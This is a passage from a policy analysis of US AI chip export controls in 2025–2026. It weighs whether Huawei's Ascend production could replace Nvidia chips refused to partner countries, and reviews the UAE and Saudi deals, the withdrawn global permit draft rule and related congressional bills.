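There is little direct evidence for or against this argument because Washington never applied the Diffusion Rule's caps. The closest test is the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed licences for Nvidia's best chips throughout 2025. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), Huawei offered buyers there and in Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors that year. It offered only its second-best model because it was making too few of the better one, the Ascend 910C. It completed no sales, and the Gulf governments negotiated with Washington for American chips instead.

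Huawei made a more serious offer to Egypt in 2026, bidding to build data centres for the government within 12 months using 2,008 chips. Of these, 1,408 were top-end Ascend 950s for training models. The other 600, for running finished models, would be either the same chips or the older 910B. Together, the chips would have about as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. Even so, the US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Cairo in September. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reported that Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology soon after the visit. It is not clear whether this replaces the project Huawei bid for.

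The Nvidia project is much larger. If a quarter of the $1 billion went on Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, Egypt would get 6,250. On paper, a B300 has almost seven times the computing power of an Ascend 950, so Huawei would have to supply about 42,000 chips to match them, some 20 times what it offered.

Malaysia may be Huawei's first real success. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It was considering the 910C chip but had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) noted that, if the project went ahead with Huawei, Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have openly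 chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

| Where | When | What Huawei offered or considered | Outcome in the latest report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf and Southeast Asia | 2025 | A couple of thousand chips of its second-best model | No completed sale |
| South Korea | 2025 | Promotion of the Ascend 950 at an event | No sale reported |
| Latin America | June 2026 | Possible use of Ascend chips | Under study |
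| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 chips, mostly Ascend 950s | Egypt announced a larger data centre using Nvidia technology |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs, number unclear | Under consideration, nothing signed |

The head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America said only that the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Before the Egyptian bid, nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips, although Huawei had been trying to sell them abroad for more than a year.

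Malaysia's case is weaker evidence for backfill than it appears. The project is meant to give the country more control over national data. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, cites one person familiar with the government's discussions who said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. A government with those motives might choose Huawei even if Washington put no limit on American chips, so removing a limit on partner sales would not necessarily win it back.

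Buying from Huawei also carries a legal risk. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere could violate US export rules, which cover some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. No government has yet openly defied that warning. If the threat is credible, Washington can discourage purchases of Huawei chips while restricting sales of American ones. Otherwise, a Malaysian purchase would show other governments that they can ignore the warning.

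Instead of turning to Huawei, a partner that is refused American chips can wait for a licence, accept conditions, or rent computing power from an American cloud company. These options are unattractive to a government that wants to own its chips, but the Gulf states chose to wait and bargain when Huawei's offer was small. Egypt may have gained from having a Huawei bid, because the bid got the State Department's attention. A partner can benefit from saying that it might buy Huawei's chips even if it doesn't want them.

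A better test may now be under way. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Tanner's *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* attributes the report to the Financial Times. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If it lasts and large buyers in those countries order from Huawei, the argument that Huawei will fill the gap left by US chips will be much stronger. The threat will look smaller if those buyers wait or move their projects elsewhere.

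### What Huawei can make

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The figures for Nvidia were 4.5 million and 5.9 million. These counts understate Nvidia's lead, because Huawei's chips are much less powerful. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main product for 2026, has about half the arithmetic performance of the four-year-old H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent.

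Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as a middle estimate and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch AI's later figure matches the aggressive estimate, so Huawei seems to have made many more chips than most people expected. But McGuire's main conclusion still holds, because even under the aggressive estimate Huawei produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

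Reports that count dies can also mislead, because a die is a single piece of silicon and a finished chip may contain several. Huawei planned to produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The 910C and the 950 each contain two computing dies, so that plan would yield at most 800,000 of these chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is nearly double that.

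One of the two components holding Huawei back is the computing die. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC also gets fewer working dies from each wafer. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into finished Huawei Ascend processors takes about eight months, compared with roughly three months for similar work at TSMC.

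The other is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the computing die. Without fast memory, the computing die spends much of its time waiting for data. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and US controls stop them from selling their latest AI memory to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for computing dies. Epoch AI now considers memory the main bottleneck.

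Huawei has partly got round the shortage with foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found computing dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's remaining stock of Samsung memory, along with memory smuggled in 2025, will be enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, and assumes that the stockpile will then be gone. Huawei may therefore soon be unable to make large numbers of the chip that Malaysia is considering. Half of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 are the 950PR, a version of the 910C's successor that has slower memory. Huawei designed it mainly for the first stage of running a model, in which the chip reads the user's request. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed, and Huawei has the 950DT for that.

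Chinese customers are already competing for those better chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so this one site could take half of that year's output. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies. At its annual conference in September, it admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

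Huawei's position is better for buyers who only want to run finished models. A ministry that wants a chatbot in the national language, for example, may not care that Huawei trails badly in training frontier models. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, and the chip also has half the B300's memory bandwidth. The two may therefore offer similar value for money on tasks limited by memory speed. Huawei also links many weaker chips into large systems, such as its CloudMatrix, which joins 384 of them, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argued in a note quoted by The Straits Times that "the effective gap is narrowing" because of such improvements.

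Huawei can also supply such a project despite its shortages. If Malaysia spent its entire 2 billion ringgit on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2 percent of Huawei's 2026 output. At half the price it would get 50,000, or a little over 3 percent. Beijing is backing a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and it might well decide that a few prominent foreign customers are worth a short delay for a Chinese lab.

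### Replacing 100,000 H100s

Huawei would find it harder to replace the chips in a larger refused order. If Washington refused a partner country 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule set for most countries up to 2027, the country would need enough Ascends to match their combined computing power.

The answer depends on how much work each Ascend does. Researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire, and a 950 has about half an H100's arithmetic performance. McGuire assumed that Huawei's 2026 output would be split equally between the two models, so the average chip counts as 0.55 of an H100:

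100,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 182,000 chips

McGuire's middle estimate for 2026 is one million chips and the aggressive one is two million, so the order would take 18 percent or 9 percent of the year's output. The table also includes Epoch AI's more recent estimate, which implies a slightly higher average of 0.59, and three estimates for 2025. It counts every 2025 chip as a 910C, which overstates Huawei's computing power because some were weaker models.

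| Year and estimate | Huawei's output (chips) | Chips needed | Share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 167,000 | 83% |
| 2025, McGuire, middle | 400,000 | 167,000 | 42% |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 167,000 | 21% |
| 2026, McGuire, middle | 1,000,000 | 182,000 | 18% |
| 2026, Epoch AI | 1,500,000 | 170,000 | 11% |
| 2026, McGuire, aggressive | 2,000,000 | 182,000 | 9% |

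The Commerce Department's figure covered all Chinese AI chips, so Huawei's own output would have been lower still on that estimate.

Huawei could fill one such order in 2026, but only by taking the chips from Chinese customers who are already short of them. The order would take about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce, excluding the 950PR, which would be a poor choice for a general-purpose data centre. The order would also be about a hundred times as large as the offer to Egypt. Nvidia makes the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in less than two days.

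Huawei could most easily replace US chips if Washington refused sales to only one country. The Diffusion Rule would have covered more than a hundred. If ten of them each wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, the total would exceed its annual output. Under a general limit on partner sales, Huawei could win some showpiece projects, but it could not supply most of the market in 2026.

The figures for the UAE support the same conclusion. Washington planned to sell it 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which McGuire calculated had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. McGuire also found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese technology companies had signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, but Lee found that much of this work was in surveillance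 and smart cities. The largest contract with a published value was a joint venture worth $206 million.

### Whether buyers would stay with Huawei

Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves, but their tools depend on thousands of routines that engineers have tuned for Nvidia's hardware over many years. Developers who switch to Huawei's Ascend chips have to use its equivalent, CANN. Engineers then have to replace any routine that CANN lacks, check that the model still gives the right results, and find out why it runs slower than expected. Epoch AI judges CANN to be far less mature than CUDA, so an Ascend probably performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest.

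The claim that customers lost to Huawei won't return to Nvidia is based on the cost of switching. A country that trained its engineers on CANN, Huawei's AI software platform, and built its public services around it would have to pay to retrain the engineers and adapt the services. Huawei also sells whole systems with their own networking, so a customer might have to replace more than the chips.

But the difficulty of switching software also makes it hard for Huawei to win customers in the first place. Most developers in partner countries use Nvidia's software. If switching is hard, they have good reason to wait for a licence or rent chips from an American company, and if it is easy, they can return to Nvidia when the limit ends. The claim that a limit does permanent damage holds only if buyers can leave Nvidia easily but find it hard to come back.

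The argument might hold for a new government data centre, which has no old software to convert and so can start with Huawei with little difficulty. Once its staff have written several years of code for Huawei's CANN software, leaving would be expensive. Malaysia and Egypt fit this description better than an established cloud company in Japan would. A limit that affects first-time buyers could therefore have longer-lasting effects than one that delays an existing customer's expansion.

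Evidence from China suggests that lock-in is weaker for running models than for training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that Chinese developers were beginning to run strong open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and to train some of them on domestic chips. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still do most of their training on Nvidia hardware but rely more on Chinese chips to run the finished models, so choosing one kind of chip evidently does not rule out using the other.

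These companies have some of the best engineers in the world and strong political reasons to make Huawei's chips work. A telecoms company in Kuala Lumpur would find it harder to switch in either direction. But it might download a Chinese model that someone else had already adapted for Ascends, and never use CANN directly. As more models come ready to run on both kinds of chip, Huawei will find it easier to win customers and harder to keep them.

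### The shortage objection

Even if Huawei could supply a partner country that was refused US chips, Nvidia might not lose a sale while its chips are scarce. McGuire observed that Nvidia could barely keep up with demand in the United States alone. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, one that it can't send to Malaysia goes to another customer, and Nvidia loses only the difference, if any, between what the two buyers would have paid.

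The United States doesn't obviously lose much influence either. If a chip goes to a French cloud company instead, another partner is using American technology. If it goes to Microsoft, it might still serve Malaysian customers remotely from a data centre elsewhere. During a shortage, a limit mainly changes who gets American chips, and the total number in use stays about the same.

This is a good reply to claims of large immediate losses, including Glueck's prediction that the Diffusion Rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent. It is a weaker reply to the industry's concern that today's orders decide who will have the customers when supply catches up. A national cloud company that spends three years with Huawei might not switch to Nvidia afterward, and the buyer who takes its place in Nvidia's queue might have bought from Nvidia anyway.

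Protecting long-term market share makes business sense, but it is a reason to oppose the limits only if Huawei can supply the refused customers and then keep them. Huawei now makes enough chips to do that for a small number of projects. Most refused buyers would still be looking for chips when the shortage ended, and Nvidia would still be the largest seller.

Because of the shortage, a government at the back of Nvidia's queue has no chips even if Washington allows the sale, so it may consider Huawei with or without a limit. If Huawei wins the order, the limit is not necessarily the cause. A rule that puts American customers first would lengthen the wait abroad and make Huawei's offers more attractive, even if Nvidia sold as many chips as before.

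### Whether the lost influence is worth more than the security

Influence over a partner's AI industry can mean revenue for American sellers that pays for research, or engineers abroad learning American tools. It can also mean conditions that the US government attaches to the chips, such as a promise to keep them away from Chinese companies. Influence through conditions depends on Washington being willing to refuse some sales. If partner governments know that fear of Huawei will always lead Washington to approve the sale in the end, they have little reason to accept conditions they dislike.

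Backfill would also reduce the computing power available in China. Huawei's output is fixed by its supply of memory, so each Ascend chip sent to Malaysia is one fewer for labs such as DeepSeek. If Huawei replaced all 100,000 H100-equivalents in the worked example, labs in China would lose about 11 percent of its 2026 production. A US official whose main aim is to slow Chinese AI development might welcome that. An official more worried about Chinese equipment in a partner's government would care about even a small installation, because Huawei's engineers would have to maintain it.

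The security gain from refusing a sale depends on what the buyer would have done with the chips. If the buyer is a front company that would have passed them to China, refusal directly reduces what Chinese developers can use, and any replacement chips from Huawei only move Chinese computing power to another country. If the buyer is an honest hospital network, refusal gains almost nothing, and even a small loss of goodwill outweighs that gain. The warning about Huawei is therefore stronger against a broad cap on all buyers in a country than against a licence requirement that officials use to stop suspicious orders, but the companies often used it against both.

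### What would make the argument stronger

As of late 2026, the first premise is plausible for some governments but unproven for most buyers. The second holds for small projects but not for large buildouts. The third cannot be tested yet because there is no foreign customer to test it on, and whether the fourth holds depends on the limit in question.

Huawei's supply is the most likely of these to change. China's memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia an advantage of about 99 times, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei could still be at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output if it used only Chinese memory. If Huawei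 also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11 percent.

In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, Peddie reported. It also plans to stack layers of computing circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without the machines that US controls keep out of China. But the first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a much more advanced process in 2028. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

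Those forecasts assume that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory keep working. If China obtained the machines, or bought memory freely from South Korea, Huawei could become a serious exporter much sooner. Either failure of the controls would strengthen the case for looser limits on chip sales to partner countries. Huawei could also have more Ascend chips to export if American companies sold large numbers of chips to China, or if Beijing decided to serve foreign customers before Chinese labs.

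The clearest sign of change would be a completed sale of tens of thousands of Ascend chips to a foreign customer that ordered more after using them. Malaysia's project might be large enough for a sale of that size.

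## Country deals in place of general limits

After May 2025, BIS still enforced its licence requirement in the Gulf but not in most other partner countries, so the Trump administration could set terms there that it could not set elsewhere. It negotiated separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have imposed similar terms worldwide, then withdrew it. In July BIS exempted a list of approved buyers in the UAE from chip licence requirements.

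Leverage for country deals was already one purpose of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But the rule gave most countries a published allowance before any bargaining began, and the Gulf states now had no such allowance to fall back on. In July 2025 the administration had not yet decided whether to write a new general rule, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*.

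### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and the United States agreed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the UAE also announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster, is at the centre of the campus. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing the cluster with several American companies, including Nvidia, which will supply GB300 chips.

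A preliminary version of the agreement allowed the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). In return, the UAE promised to invest as much in American data centres as in its own. It also accepted security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (Fudan University, 2026). That pledge must cover far more than a chip deal, because a million of Nvidia's best processors, at about $40,000 each, would cost $40 billion, less than 3 percent of it.

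Less is public about the Saudi terms. The Commerce Department has said Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, agreed to invest in the United States. The Saudi government also had to give Washington assurances before its companies could buy advanced chips, according to a document Alper and Nellis described for Reuters in March 2026.

The first large approval came on 19 November 2025, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at an investment forum. The Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Accounts of the decision don't make clear whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share that total.

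Either way, it was a small part of what the buyers wanted. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Stargate UAE also needs many more than 35,000, since 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, a ninth of its planned power. This estimate assumes roughly 3 kilowatts per processor, based on a plan Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity.

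The approval was large, however, by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. A GB300 has about 3.4 times the arithmetic performance of an H100, so 35,000 of them equal about 120,000 H100s. The rule's basic cap for a middle-group country was 50,000 H100s over three years.

Approving chips in batches gave Washington a way to hold its partners to their promises. A buyer that has received 6 percent of its order has good reason to comply until the rest arrives, if it believes officials would stop a later batch.

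Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personal ties to Gulf leaders that the company would struggle to replace after his resignation. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but focus more on compliance. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the deals would survive because they were based on agreements between governments.

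### The draft global permit rule

On 26 February 2026 the Commerce Department sent the White House a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review. According to the official description, reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and provide "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad.

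The document's contents leaked on 5 March. Companies would have needed US permission for nearly all AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Officials would have reviewed applications case by case, with requirements that grew with the size of the installation. The table follows Alper and Nellis's account of the document.

| Size of installation | Reported requirement |
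| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 chips | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Fudan University's analysis counts these chips as GB300s or their equivalent. On that basis, the draft allowed larger purchases than the Diffusion Rule did. A buyer's government could have secured 100,000 chips by giving assurances. Those chips equal about 340,000 H100s, nearly seven times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire country.

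The draft was stricter for close allies, though, because their companies would have had to apply for licences instead of signing a certificate. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s and would have needed US government approval for its European sites.

The top tier is the hardest to interpret because the accounts differ. Reuters described a requirement for either investment or security guarantees, while Fudan University, working from press reports, described both as compulsory. If Reuters was right, a rich government could have gained permission by investing, without securing the data centre.

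Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft rule could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI data centres more secure. But because it required licences everywhere, he worried that the administration wanted leverage over its allies more than security. The Commerce Department's reply partly supported his concern. The department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Middle East, where two countries had agreed to invest in the United States. It also said it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

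A senior White House official said the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls", according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). The official said Trump opposed anything that resembled Biden's restrictions and wanted to encourage exports.

Nvidia and AMD did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment. Both companies' shares fell when the news broke, but Nvidia recovered to close up 0.2 percent, while AMD closed down 1.3 percent, according to Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026). Investors may have doubted that the rule would survive, or they may have thought it would do little harm because, as Axios noted, a permit system could speed up foreign sales as well as slow them.

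The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the leak. Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* that the government's notice gave no details. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quoted an official who said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft" and described the earlier discussions as preliminary. But the department had submitted it as a final rule, which suggests that at least some officials thought it was nearly ready. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.

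The White House's public objection fits that explanation. Chipmakers had an interest in stopping the draft and may have lobbied privately, but no public evidence shows that they caused the withdrawal. The government never published the text, so outsiders can't check the reported tiers or determine what the top one required. The draft was supposed to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule, so its withdrawal also left that rule in the regulations.

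On 16 March another part of the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program. It invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications to sell abroad. The Commerce Secretary would choose among the proposals in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy. Fudan University's analysis describes the programme as a way to steer AI exports without reviewing every transaction. The programme may have that effect if foreign governments prefer packages backed by Washington, but it does not replace a licence requirement, which can stop a sale.

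### The UAE upgrade of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside America's closest partners. It also removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, the group for concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Freifeld reported that this made the UAE the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export-control regimes, through which governments coordinate controls on sensitive goods. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

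Moving the UAE into Country Group A:5 would by itself have ended the 2023 chip licence requirement for most buyers there, because BIS does not enforce it in A:5 countries. BIS therefore included a special provision in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) that kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Expiry |
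| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | None |
| G42 and the cloud company Core42 | No licence | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | None stated |
| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

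The government and the eight American companies can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, for example to import thermal cameras for guarding data centres. G42 and Core42 received permission only for chips and related computing equipment. The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors.

The final recipient and every end user of an export must be on the list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). An unlisted company can ask to be added. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, then has 30 days to decide.

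This exemption is mainly for US companies, but it also covers the Emirati government and two local firms. Unlike Microsoft, a French cloud company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence. Nvidia benefits because it can sell to both the hyperscalers and G42 without waiting for a decision on each order.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips the approved recipients may import, so the UAE's main buyers no longer need approval for each batch. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration over companies like G42. BIS estimated that the rule would eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said experts thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

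BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and said the UAE had played a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also said the UAE was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. BIS added that the UAE had a strong export-control system and that an American export-control officer stationed there worked with local authorities.

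Emirati officials had pressed for this, seeking the same sales that American companies wanted. The *Journal* reported that they had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House soon after the strikes began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after Washington named it a major defence partner in 2016. The UAE had held similar status since 2024.

### Objections about diversion and the Trump family's business

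Critics worried about who would use the chips. Freifeld reported that G42's earlier licences had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but said this did not show it could keep a data centre secure.

Sobolik's distinction matters because much of BIS's case was about the UAE's value as a military partner. The export-control officer and the UAE's own laws are more relevant to diversion. They may help detect a shipment of servers leaving the country, but would be less useful if a Chinese customer rented the servers remotely. The July rule kept existing restrictions on prohibited users and uses but removed the licence review in which officials could have questioned G42 about its customers before each sale.

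Other critics questioned the administration's motives. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Tahnoon, who is also behind MGX, had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she also said he had made $263 million in connection with the deal.

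A second financial link was MGX's use of World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to make a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. Its issuer can earn interest on the money that backs the tokens, so a $2 billion transaction was valuable to the issuer of a new coin.

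Warren called the July rule corrupt and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The *Journal* reported that the White House denied any conflict of interest. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

The rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced the decision, but that is weak support for the administration, since nobody would expect a published regulation to mention an improper motive. The critics have shown that people with a stake in the Trump family's business benefited, but not that anyone changed the policy because of that stake. The UAE's help in the war is a plausible alternative explanation. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because BIS promised the firm favourable treatment without saying what it had done to earn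 it.

### Which promises Washington can still enforce

The conditions in these deals serve different purposes. Removing Huawei equipment from a data centre protects security but brings no money to the United States. Matching investment brings in money, but it does not make servers in the partner country any harder to misuse.

Matching investment arguably protects security indirectly. If the UAE pays for as much computing power in the United States as it builds at home, its own growth need not reduce America's share of the world total. BIS made a similar argument when it said the July rule would not compromise the American buildout. But this works only if the money adds data centres that nobody would otherwise have built. If power or chip supply limits American construction, Emirati money may just replace money from someone else.

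The requirement that G42 and Core42 become US companies by April 2027 or apply again for approval could serve both purposes. People familiar with the discussions told the *Journal* that G42 planned to have mainly American owners. Those owners would share in its profits, and American regulators would have more power over its management. But the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the rule does not define what makes a company American. If G42 converts and later breaks the rules, punishing it would also hurt American shareholders.

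When a partner breaks a commitment, Washington's strongest response is to block chips that have not yet been delivered. It can do this with Saudi Arabia, where companies still need licences. In the UAE, BIS could remove a recipient from the approved list quickly, because export rules need no prior public comment. But officials would have to decide to act, and removing Microsoft or Oracle would punish an American company for what might be the UAE government's fault.

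G42's approval is easier to end than those of the UAE government and the eight American companies, which have no expiry date. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, so an official who doubts G42's security could let it lapse without having to persuade the rest of the government to revoke it.

Washington can't easily take back chips that are already installed. It can cut off replacements and newer models, but that threat works slowly because the old chips keep running. A security promise is therefore most useful if the partner has to keep it before delivery. Before approving a shipment, officials can check that Huawei equipment is gone, but not whether an operator will refuse a Chinese customer two years later.

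Investment promises are easier to verify because officials can count the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its July announcement that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment, but the rule does not make licence-free access to chips depend on that promise. If the investment fell short, BIS could still shorten the list on foreign-policy grounds, though the rule would not require it to.

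Even when a partner invests what it promised, the money can make a security promise harder to enforce. American projects waiting for the next Emirati payment would lose from a dispute over G42's customers, and the UAE could threaten to delay that payment. The Huawei condition gives the UAE no comparable leverage.

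## Bills in Congress: American buyers first and chip tracking

While the administration bargained with one government at a time, members of Congress from both parties tried to write chip limits into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, so members attach bills to it that might not pass alone. In 2025 they tried and failed to attach the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Two of the three bills they are trying to attach in 2026 would bind partner countries more directly. One would have the Commerce Department track AI chips shipped abroad, and the other would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own companies.

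### How the GAIN AI Act narrowed

GAIN AI stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. On 2 September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted an early text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, proposed nearly the same wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Both texts combined a licence requirement with a rule about who could buy first, and the licence requirement covered different countries from the buying rule.

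The licence requirement covered every country outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6, which include most of America's closest partners. With the Diffusion Rule no longer enforced, the amendment would have restored a general limit for countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. It set no cap but did not exempt small orders, so a Malaysian university buying ten chips would have needed a licence. Poland, which the Diffusion Rule had put in its middle group, is in A:5, so sales there would not have needed one.

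The rule giving American buyers priority applied only to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern". The September texts defined a country of concern as one that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A partner country that let China use a naval base could have qualified, which would have put American buyers ahead of its cloud companies. The texts did not require the director to publish a list of countries of concern.

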